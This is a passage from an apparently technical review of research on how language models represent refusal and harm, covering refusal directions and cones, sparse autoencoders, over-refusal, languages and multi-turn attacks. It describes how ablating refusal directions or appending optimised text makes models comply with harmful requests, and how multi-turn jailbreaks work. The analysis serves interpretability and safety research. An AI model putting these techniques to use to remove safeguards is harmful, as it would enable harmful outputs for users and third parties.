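| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score by 8.0 points, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it by 4.4. Both ablations removed about the same amount of refusal behaviour, so the loss of refusal can't explain the other 3.6 points. That part of the drop looked like entanglement but came from the choice of direction. Across the seven models, the average drop was 5.6 points with the difference-in-means direction and 3.1 with the optimised one.

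A difference in means is prone to this error because it includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Suppose $r = g + m$, where $g$ controls refusal and $m$ is whatever else the harmful prompts had more of, such as talk of crime or conspiracy. Ablating $r$ then also disturbs how the model handles those topics. Arditi and colleagues' selection step discards the worst candidate directions, but sometimes leaves few to choose from. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token position gave a direction that both induced refusal and passed the test for side effects.

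The remaining 4.4 points could reflect a real dependence, but they could also reflect further imprecision, since the search protected the model's behaviour only on a general set of harmless instructions. Wollschläger and colleagues varied the weight on that protection in Qwen 2.5 3B, the model in which the optimised direction had helped least. As the weight rose, average side effects on four benchmarks kept shrinking, with little loss of effect on refusal, until the ablation abruptly stopped working. The standard setting therefore had not minimised the side effects. Some of the loss may also reflect reduced caution rather than reduced capability. If a model declines to endorse a conspiracy theory partly because it is cautious, making it less cautious will lower its TruthfulQA score even if it knows as much as before.

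Ablating the optimised direction preserved general knowledge better than ablating the difference-in-means direction in Llama 3 8B, but not in Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3 8B scored 58.1 on MMLU before ablation, 55.5 after ablating the difference-in-means direction and 58.2 after ablating the optimised one. The corresponding scores for Gemma 2 2B were 30.5, 30.3 and 29.3.

### From directions to cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several directions at once. An $N$-dimensional refusal cone is the set

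$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\},$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_N$ are perpendicular vectors of length one and every direction in the set has both refusal properties. A one-dimensional cone is a ray from the origin, a two-dimensional one is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional one is the corner between three axes. Making the basis vectors perpendicular prevents the search from returning several near-copies of the same vector.

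The coefficients must be non-negative because adding $-b_1$ pushes the model away from refusal and could cancel the effect of adding $b_2$. Ablation also needs this restriction. If a harmful prompt's activation has a component of 1 along both $b_1$ and $b_2$, ablating $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ removes both components, but ablating $(b_1-b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ removes nothing, because the activation is perpendicular to it. The plane containing a two-dimensional refusal cone can therefore include directions that have no influence on refusal.

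The search for a cone uses the same loss as before, applied to the basis vectors and to random directions between them. Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. In higher-dimensional cones, more of the sampled directions had little effect. This happened less in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams can hold more perpendicular directions that influence refusal (5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one).

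In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions complement one another by sampling several and counting the best result for each prompt. This score rose with the dimension of the cone up to four and then stopped rising. They take this to mean that the model does not support a larger cone, although their search may have missed a fifth suitable vector.

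Under a strict reading of the definition, one ineffective direction disqualifies a cone. The figure of five is therefore a size at which many sampled directions still worked, not a measurement of how many dimensions refusal has. Sampling also provides the least evidence where a cone is most likely to fail. Wollschläger and colleagues observe that the basis vectors, which lie at the cone's edges, tend to deteriorate first, but if 256 samples are spread uniformly through a five-dimensional cone, only about seven will fall within 20 degrees of a basis vector.

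### Whether one direction could look like a cone

A model that uses only one direction for refusal could produce much of this evidence. Suppose the model refuses whenever its activation extends far enough along a direction $w$, and that a harmful prompt produces the activation $s\,w$. Choose $N$ perpendicular vectors spaced evenly around $w$, so that $w = (b_1+\dots+b_N)/\sqrt{N}$. Ablating a direction at an angle $\theta$ to $w$ reduces the component along $w$ from $s$ to

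$$s\,(1-\cos^2\theta),$$

while adding $\alpha$ times the same direction increases it by $\alpha\cos\theta$. For a basis vector, $\cos^2\theta = 1/N$.

With two basis vectors, ablating either one halves the component along $w$, which could easily take it below the model's threshold. Adding either one moves the activation 71 per cent as far along $w$ as adding $w$ itself would. Both basis vectors, and every direction between them, could therefore pass the tests for a refusal direction, although the model responds only to $w$. With five basis vectors, ablating one removes only 20 per cent of the component, but adding one still moves the activation 45 per cent as far along $w$ as adding $w$ would.

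This model predicts that directions at the edges of a cone will fail first as its dimension grows, and that adding directions will keep working after ablating them stops working. Wollschläger and colleagues found both patterns. In the Qwen 2.5 family, even cones whose directions often failed under ablation consisted almost entirely of directions that induced refusal when added. This asymmetry isn't universal. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that the lower-ranked directions of a refusal subspace in Qwen 3 8B barely induced refusal when added.

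The test on Gemma 2 2B provides some evidence against the one-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues compared responses under directions sampled from the four-dimensional cone with an equal number of randomised responses under a single optimised direction. The cone did better with few samples, which suggests that different directions work on different prompts. The advantage disappeared with more samples, when randomness in the responses mattered more than the choice of direction.

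Cones also occur outside refusal. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to simple factual statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which models had to judge with a yes or no. They sampled 64 directions from each cone and measured how often ablating them made a correct answer wrong. The table gives the average percentage.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
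|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that truth, too, has a multidimensional structure. But a strong enough search might find a cone around almost any direction that controls a model's answers. Running the search on a property that a model has been shown to store along one direction would help decide between these explanations.

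The figures for Qwen 2.5 3B also show how noisy the search can be. The model scores 78.9 with a four-dimensional cone but only 45.1 with a two-dimensional one. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so the model should be able to score about as well with two dimensions, and the lower score more likely reflects a poor search than a limit of the model.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

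The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, but they may not be separate mechanisms. Ablating a direction $v$ is guaranteed to leave the component along a perpendicular direction $r$ unchanged only at the point of ablation, because later layers compute new contributions from what remains. If an MLP reads the component along $v$ and writes a proportional amount along $r$, ablating $v$ will weaken the component along $r$ from the next layer onwards.

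Wollschläger and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions reduced the expression of the other in later layers. One was the difference-in-means direction, and the other was optimised to be perpendicular to it. They measured expression on 128 harmful prompts as the cosine similarity between each direction and the last token's activation at each layer. The effect recurred in other models and on a larger set of harmful prompts.

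They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer $l$ in the set,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big).$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ after ablating $\mu$ at that layer and all earlier ones. The comparison includes nonlinear effects because the model runs its attention blocks and MLPs before the measurement.

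To find such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues penalized any change in these cosine similarities. They built a set of five directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and the earlier ones. Ablating any of the five reduced refusal significantly more than ablating random vectors, although the later ones had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the first independent direction and the difference-in-means direction barely affected each other's expression.

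The one-direction account does not easily explain this result. If ablating $b_1$ halves the component along $w$, any layer that reads $w$ will respond differently, and its output would probably change the expression of $b_2$ too. An independent pair could arise only if the layers in the comparison made little use of $w$. This remains possible because Wollschläger and colleagues applied their penalty only to the first 90 per cent of layers. Applying it closer to the output constrained the model's response too much, as expected, since all the routes to refusal must end in similar words. Independent directions may therefore represent separately computed reasons to refuse that feed into one decision at the end.

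Wollschläger and colleagues also ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The effect grew with each added direction. With four, it exceeded the effect of ablating the difference-in-means direction, and further directions added progressively less. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. They read the growth as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. The growth alone doesn't show this, because ablating several perpendicular directions that each overlap with $w$ would also remove more of $w$ with each one, so the evidence for separate mechanisms has to come from the independence measurements.

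An optimiser can find vectors that no prompt would ever produce, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether these directions have anything to do with how the model processes text. They searched for text that would weaken the first independent direction when appended to harmful prompts. The texts they found did so, which means that harmful prompts express the direction to begin with. With these texts appended, the model complied 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. However, the search also rewarded texts for making the model start to comply, so the change in the direction may not have caused all of the compliance. The direction is also fairly weak, since ablating the difference-in-means direction gave harmful compliance scores between 53 and 80 per cent across the seven models.

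There is also evidence of redundancy in the weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for choosing the 1 per cent of neurons most relevant to refusal in four models. Only 3 to 6 per cent of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both, yet changing either set could install refusal. The paper links this to the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. But many different neurons could also write to the same direction, so redundancy in the weights is compatible with a single refusal direction in the activations.

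Wollschläger and colleagues name two limits of their work. They optimised all the directions on the same example responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and they can't rule out other regions of activation space that also control refusal. The shared examples may matter a good deal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, fine-tuned a small model, OLMo 2 1B, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts and varied only how the refusals began. With more varied openings, the model's refusal activations spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction had less effect. If the wording of refusals shapes their geometry this much, a search based on one style of refusal may miss directions that another style would reveal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions computed separately for eleven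 categories of refusal differ considerably.

### What a cone implies for a sparse autoencoder

Wollschläger and colleagues did not examine SAEs. Their refusal cones describe which directions change the model's behaviour when a researcher intervenes, whereas an SAE learns from how activations are distributed on ordinary text. So even if refusal fills a five-dimensional cone, a dictionary of single directions is not necessarily the wrong tool for representing it. Irreducibility also concerns the distribution of activations, so a refusal cone does not imply that refusal is irreducible.

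In the one-direction model, all harmful prompts lie on the ray along $w$, so a single latent pointing along $w$ would reconstruct them perfectly. Interventions on the same model could still reveal a cone of several dimensions. The SAE would have missed nothing, because the extra dimensions describe how the model tolerates or responds to artificial changes.

There is some evidence about how refusal activations are actually distributed. Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation for each of 60 harmful prompts and stacked the results into a matrix $M$. Its stable rank is

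$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, a measure of how far the points extend along their dominant direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the points lie on one line through the origin and $k$ if they extend equally along $k$ perpendicular directions. In OLMo 2 1B, it was around 1 to 3 on several sets of harmful prompts. The shift from harmless to harmful was therefore concentrated in very few directions.

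The stable rank can be low, however, even when activations vary in several directions, because it includes the shift that all harmful prompts share. For example, if harmful prompts are all shifted by 3 units along one direction and vary around that point with a variance of 1 along each of five directions, including the direction of the shift, the stable rank is only $(9+5)/(9+1)=1.4$. A low stable rank explains why one direction can be so effective, but we can't infer from it whether one latent would be enough to describe refusal.

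Even if harmful prompts do spread out across a refusal cone, the form of an SAE suits that shape. Apart from a constant offset, an SAE's output is a non-negative combination of fixed directions, and so is every element of a cone. Five latents with decoder directions $b_1,\dots,b_5$ could produce every vector in the five-dimensional cone and nothing outside it. A whole five-dimensional subspace, in which coefficients can be negative, would take at least six latents. Neither case requires the large number of latents that an SAE might use to tile a curved surface.

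Training might not find those five latents, however. Reconstructing a unit vector in the middle of the cone would require all five to be active, with activations summing to $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$, while a single latent pointing at the middle would need an activation of only 1. If most harmful prompts lie near the middle, a sparsity penalty will favour the single latent, and the SAE may describe prompts nearer the edges poorly.

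*EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing unnecessary refusals of emotional messages, already treats refusal as something a group of latents represents together. It selects the latents whose decoder directions are most similar or most opposed to a refusal direction, and takes the subspace they span. This is a practical way to use a group of latents, but it doesn't test whether the group covers a refusal cone. The selection compares latents with only one direction, so it could miss a latent that matches another part of the cone. The full span also allows negative coefficients, which refusal cones and SAE outputs don't.

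To show that a few latents can't represent a refusal cone, a researcher would first need to know how real activations are arranged within it. They could project activations from many harmful and harmless prompts onto the subspace that contains the cone and check whether they vary in angle or only in length. If the activations vary only in length, they lie on a ray and one latent is enough. The researcher should also exclude any part of the cone that real activations never reach, because an SAE has no data from which to learn it.

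For the directions that remain, the question is how well a small group of latents can rebuild them. For each such direction $r$, one could compute the smallest error that $k$ latents allow,

$$E_k(r)=\min_{|J|=k,\;a_j\ge 0}\Big\lVert r-\sum_{j\in J}a_j d_j\Big\rVert,$$

where $J$ is the chosen group of latents, with activations $a_j$ and decoder directions $d_j$, and see how quickly it falls as $k$ increases. To cover the cone as a whole, the same group would have to work for all the directions, not a different group for each. Random directions from the space that activations occupy would provide a baseline, since a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents can approximate almost any vector if $k$ is large enough.

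The latents could fit the cone poorly without affecting refusal if the model doesn't use what they leave out. To test this, the researcher would replace the part of each activation in the cone's subspace with the latents' reconstruction of it, then check whether the model still refuses the same prompts. If refusals disappeared, and restoring the reconstruction error brought them back, the latents would have missed something the model uses. This would be evidence against SAEs in general, rather than one badly trained dictionary, only if SAEs with more latents and a higher L0 also missed it.

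## Context-dependent directions and nonlinear boundaries in harm and refusal

The tests for a refusal cone treat each direction as having the same meaning on every prompt. If a direction's meaning depends on context, averaging over many prompts can hide that dependence.

### A direction whose sign depends on context

Suppose a model represents harm along a single direction $v$ of length one, but the type of text determines the sign. A harmful request adds $+v$ when it is an ordinary question and $-v$ when it is part of a story, while a harmless request adds nothing. Leaving out everything else in the activation,

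$$x = s\,h\,v,$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and $s$ is $+1$ for questions and $-1$ for stories. If half of the harmful prompts are questions and half are stories, their activations average to zero. So do those of the harmless prompts, so the difference in means is zero even though the activations contain everything needed to identify harm.

A linear classifier can't solve the problem either. Along $v$, the harmless prompts lie at 0 and the harmful prompts at $-1$ and $+1$, so any single threshold misclassifies at least one group. If half of all prompts are harmful, the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent. But the squared readout $(v\cdot x)^2$ and the absolute readout $|v\cdot x|$ both equal $h$.

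As with any property that runs both ways along an axis, an SAE needs two latents here, one with the decoder direction $v$ and the other with $-v$. With a ReLU encoder and no offsets, the sum of their activations is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-v\cdot x)=|v\cdot x|,$$

so the pair recovers harm. Each latent alone responds to harm in only one type of text. Someone who inspected them separately might label them "harmful question" and "harmful story" and conclude that the model has no general representation of harm.

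Interventions would also be hard to interpret. Ablating $v$ removes the model's representation of harm in both types of text, but the difference in means would not have revealed $v$. Adding $v$ to a harmless question makes the model represent it as harmful, whereas adding it to a harmful story cancels the representation of harm.

The code is linear within each type of text but nonlinear across the two, because the model has to multiply $v\cdot x$ by $s$ to recover $h$, and the product of two varying quantities is not a linear function of them. A context-dependent direction can therefore be a nonlinear code even if all the activations lie on one line.

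Unbalanced data can hide the problem. If 90 per cent of the harmful prompts are questions, the difference in means is $0.8v$, and a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 is correct on 95 per cent of a test set with the same mix. On stories alone, its accuracy falls to the chance level of 50 per cent.

A small change to the example gives a different lesson. Let the model also represent the type of text along a perpendicular direction $c$, and let harmless prompts lie opposite harmful ones:

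$$x = s\,c + s\,y\,v, \qquad y=\pm 1.$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ for harmful prompts and $-1$ for harmless ones. A classifier that reads along $v$ and was trained only on questions gets every story wrong. Yet the coordinates $s$ and $sy$ are ordinary linear features, and only harm, as the researcher has labelled it, is nonlinear. The Othello model that Lee and colleagues discuss is a real example, since whether a black stone belongs to the current player depends on whose turn it is. When a direction reverses, the same activations may have another description in which no direction reverses.

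### Factuality and ethics directions that reverse

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind report reversals in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and recorded the activation at the answer token, once with "Yes" filled in and once with "No". They then trained a logistic regression, a type of linear classifier, to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To measure how well the classifier separated the answers to a set of questions, they computed

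$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means that the classifier mostly has them the wrong way round.

In the simplest test, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the real answers. Two examples follow. The margin fell sharply after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical versus unethical answers also reversed. Both effects appeared again in Qwen 3 14B, with more noise.

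Lampinen and colleagues recognised that their direction might represent the answer the model is expected to give rather than the factual one, so they retrained the classifier with opposite-day prompts included. The new direction tracked factuality with or without the instruction. No such direction exists in the sign-flip example, so the opposite-day reversal wasn't a pure sign-flip code. The model had a stable linear representation of factuality, at least for general questions, and the original classifier had also picked up something else.

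However, the improved direction reversed for some questions in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a published conversation about a model's consciousness, and another in which an assistant makes increasingly mystical claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The direction still separated the answers to general questions correctly, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as its accuracy (in per cent) shows.

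| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

They attribute the reversals to role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, which make the pretence explicit, had much less effect. The margin partly recovered when they added an exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier answers about chakras. The effect also varied with model size, as the reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter version.

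These results fit a steady feature for "what this speaker would say" at least as well as they fit a factuality feature that changes sign. To decide between them, a researcher could train one linear classifier on many varied conversations and test it on new ones. If it identified factual answers whatever role the model was playing, the model would have a steady representation of factuality. If it failed where a nonlinear classifier trained on the same activations succeeded, a context-dependent representation would be more likely.

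Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model along a direction measured just before the answer. Without a conversation, steering made the model more likely to answer yes. After the chakras conversation, it had the opposite effect, but after the consciousness conversation, it worked as intended. The effect of steering can therefore reverse, as in the sign-flip example, and success in one long conversation doesn't predict success in another.

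This experiment did not intervene on the answer-token directions that reversed, so it is unclear whether the model uses them. The study also covers few conversations and doesn't measure refusal. The closest concept to harm that it examines is ethics, and it tested the ethics direction only on opposite day. The study is relevant to SAEs because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, researchers usually interpret a latent as though it had the same meaning throughout a text. A label based on short prompts could be wrong by the end of a long conversation.

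### Separate directions for harm and refusal

A direction can also seem to depend on context when it mixes two stable features that usually, but not always, occur together. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two sets combines the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. At the token that marks the end of the user's turn, they clustered by refusal, regardless of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the distinction with steering experiments. A model can therefore represent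 a request as harmful and still comply with it, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from the difference between harmful prompts and matched harmless ones, and a refusal direction from the difference between refusals and compliant responses. The absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. This is not strong evidence of separation by itself, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, and the two directions came from different token positions.

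Steering provides better evidence. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 throughout generation, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it would otherwise have answered, but only 4 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding a random vector of the same size made it refuse about 13 per cent of those harmful requests, and adding the refusal direction had almost no effect. A harm direction perpendicular to the refusal direction can therefore cause refusal, presumably because later computation responds to it.

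Adding the harm direction during a single pass through the model made refusal words more likely at layer 10, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. Adding the direction led to refusals only when it was repeated at every step of generation. An experimenter who measured only the next-word prediction after one pass could wrongly conclude that harm and refusal are unrelated, even though harm affects refusal over a full response.

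Any claim of entanglement should therefore specify whether it concerns how the model recognises harm or how it decides to refuse. A model might need its knowledge of chemistry to recognise that a chemistry request is dangerous, yet refuse through a general mechanism that doesn't use that knowledge.

### Over-refusal in different tasks

Researchers can also study refusal without harm through over-refusal, where a model refuses safe requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to judge the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied these errors in Llama 3.1 8B across sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, code-breaking and answering questions from supplied documents.

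They computed a global refusal direction by taking the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refused and subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts that it answered. They compared the effect of ablating this direction to that of a steering method that takes the task into account. The table gives refusal rates as percentages.

| Type of request | No intervention | Global direction ablated | Task-specific steering |
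|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 65 | 20 | 30 |
| Safe, but prone to over-refusal | 55 | 25 | 0 |

Another table in the paper lists the initial refusal rate for harmful requests as 68 per cent. Ablating the global direction reduced correct refusals by 45 percentage points and over-refusals by only 30, so the direction contributes to both. The task-specific method eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the correct refusals. These figures come from single runs.

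In the middle layers, the activations clustered mainly by task. The silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.45 for clustering by task but only 0.17 for the split between refused and answered prompts within a task. So the model represented a wrongly refused translation request much like the translation requests it answered.

Maskey and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each task and asked how much of these directions a single best direction could capture. They repeated this in two other models on a larger set of twelve tasks.

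| Model | Harmful requests (per cent captured) | Over-refusals (per cent captured) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5 | 67.3 |

They conclude that refusal of harmful requests has one direction for all tasks, while the directions for over-refusal vary by task. The difference is large only in Llama, where over-refusal activations also needed more principal components than harmful-refusal activations to account for 80 per cent of their variance.

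Measurement error could explain part of this difference. The activations of wrongly refused prompts lie only a short distance from those of answered prompts in the same task, and some task averages come from few such refusals (13 for sentiment analysis and 18 for translation in the larger collection). Even if six tasks shared exactly the same true direction, independent errors would make their estimates differ. The best single direction would capture about 92 per cent of the set if the true shift were three times as long as the error, but only about 58 per cent if the two were equally long. Resampling the prompts within each task would show how much of Llama's gap remains after allowing for such errors.

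Even if over-refusal does use a different direction for each task, each task could have its own linear feature, and a linear readout could add them up. The evidence therefore doesn't point to a sign flip or a curve. An SAE might learn one latent for refused translations and another for refused sentiment analysis. Both latents would mix safety content with task content, but that would not show that the model's ability to translate depends on its tendency to refuse.

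### Languages

Language is a useful context to vary because translation leaves a request's meaning roughly unchanged. Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that a refusal direction taken from any language in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests also works in other languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested the claim on Qwen 2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered.

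| Language of the requests | No ablation | English direction ablated | The language's own direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 72.2 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 92.0 |

At the layer where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir one was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Yet ablating the English direction removed most of the refusals that remained in Bashkir, while ablating the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often. These results count against taking the low similarity as a sign that the model represents refusal differently in Bashkir.

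The way researchers compute these directions may explain the results. Without ablation, the model answers 88 per cent of harmful requests in Bashkir, so computing the difference between harmful and harmless prompts mostly means comparing two sets of requests that the model answers, and the resulting vector may have nothing to do with refusal. The results are easier to explain if the model uses one refusal direction in all four languages and Bashkir prompts activate it only weakly.

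Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was more similar to the English one in later layers, while the Tajik direction was more similar to it in earlier layers, so comparing languages at a single layer can exaggerate the difference between them. The study covers only one model, and its prompts were machine-translated. Ivanova could only partly check the translations, using knowledge of other languages.

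The recognition of harm seems to vary less across languages. In the middle of Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between the harm directions for English and for the Indian languages, and about 0.95 among the Indian languages. Later computation differed more. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The experts most associated with harm in English overlapped substantially with those in the Indian languages at layer 11, but no more than chance at the last layer. The model may therefore represent harm similarly across languages but process it differently afterwards, which could help explain why it refuses less reliably outside English.

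### Attacks spread over several turns

Husieva and Alvarez looked for changes in the harm direction during multi-turn attacks, conversations in which individual messages can look harmless but together lead towards a harmful goal. They used three automated methods to generate these conversations and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Using matched harmful and harmless goals, they computed difference-in-means directions from single prompts and from the final turns of conversations. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example would score higher along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one.

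Harm became easier to identify as the conversations progressed, and giving the model the whole conversation generally worked better than giving it only the latest message. The attacks therefore didn't seem to succeed by hiding harm from the model. But Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later messages may simply state the harmful goal more openly. They ran no interventions to test whether the model uses the directions, so the results are correlational.

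Directions from the three attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity, but each could identify harm in the other methods' conversations to some extent. Husieva and Alvarez take this to mean that attacks follow different paths through a shared harm subspace. The same pattern could arise from a single harm direction $g$ combined with the style of each method:

$$r_1=g+m_1,\qquad r_2=g+m_2.$$

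If the style vectors $m_1$ and $m_2$ are perpendicular to each other and to $g$, and twice as long as $g$, the cosine similarity between $r_1$ and $r_2$ is only $1/(1+4)=0.2$, although both contain $g$. Comparing harmful and harmless conversations written in the same style would help remove $m_1$ and $m_2$. The results of these experiments can be explained without assuming that the harm direction reverses.

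### Why projection plots can't establish curvature

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit claim that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded last-token activations for harmful and harmless prompts in six small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2 and Bloom families. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, nonlinear methods designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

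They measured the separation between the two groups with the generalized discrimination value,

$$\mathrm{GDV}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\big(\bar d_{\text{within}}-\bar d_{\text{between}}\big),$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and each $\bar d$ is an average distance between points in the same group or in different groups, after rescaling every axis to a standard deviation of one half. A value of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation. The table gives the best value at any layer for the larger model of each family.

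| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | −0.44 | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Bloom 3B | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.66 |

The nonlinear methods produced clearer separation in all six models, and Hildebrandt and colleagues infer that refusal is nonlinear. But GDV depends partly on how compact the clusters are, and a straight line can separate groups that aren't compact. For example, if harmful prompts lie on one vertical line in a two-dimensional plot and equally many harmless prompts lie on another, each spread normally along its line, a straight boundary separates them perfectly. Yet their GDV is only −0.45, which is within the range of the PCA scores across the six models. If a nonlinear method squeezed the same two groups into tight clusters at opposite corners, the score would approach −1.

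PCA also ignores the labels, so the components it finds could reflect the topic or length of the prompts. If harm varies along the tenth principal component, a plot of the first two can show complete overlap even though a linear classifier trained on the full space would separate the groups perfectly. t-SNE and UMAP use neighbour relationships in the full space, so they may separate groups that overlap in a two-dimensional PCA plot even when those groups are linearly separable.

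The shapes in these plots are also hard to interpret because t-SNE and UMAP distort distances between clusters and, with some settings, can split a continuous cloud of points or show clusters in random data. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that subclusters of harmful prompts may correspond to finer features. Even if they do, several types of harm could each have their own linear direction.

It's also unclear how much the plots reflect refusal, because the labels record whether a prompt came from a harmful or a harmless dataset, not whether the model refused it. In Qwen 2 0.5B, PCA separated the groups best in the first of 24 layers, where differences in wording are a likely explanation. Maskey and colleagues raise the same concern about their own classifier. It distinguished harmful refusals from over-refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, but the two kinds of prompt came from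 different datasets and used different words.

A better-controlled experiment would match prompts for topic and wording, train linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations, and compare their accuracy on new prompts. If the linear classifier were as accurate, the experiment would provide no evidence that the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is curved.

To check the plots, the researcher could generate artificial activations from two normal distributions with the same means and covariances as the real groups. This data has no curved manifold, so if t-SNE or UMAP produced similar shapes from it, the shapes in the original plots would not be evidence of curvature in the model.

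Local dimension provides a more direct test. A small section of a circle is nearly straight, so it needs only one principal component, while the whole circle needs two. A flat disc needs two at either scale. If small neighbourhoods of harmful prompts consistently had fewer dimensions than the full set, that would suggest a curve, although separate clusters could produce the same pattern. The researcher would also have to show that position along the curve changes continuously with something meaningful, such as the severity of a request. Finally, moving an activation along the proposed curve should change the model's behaviour more predictably than moving it in a straight line between the same points, much as Bhalla and colleagues tested movement between weekdays.

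### Kernel methods and nonlinear probes

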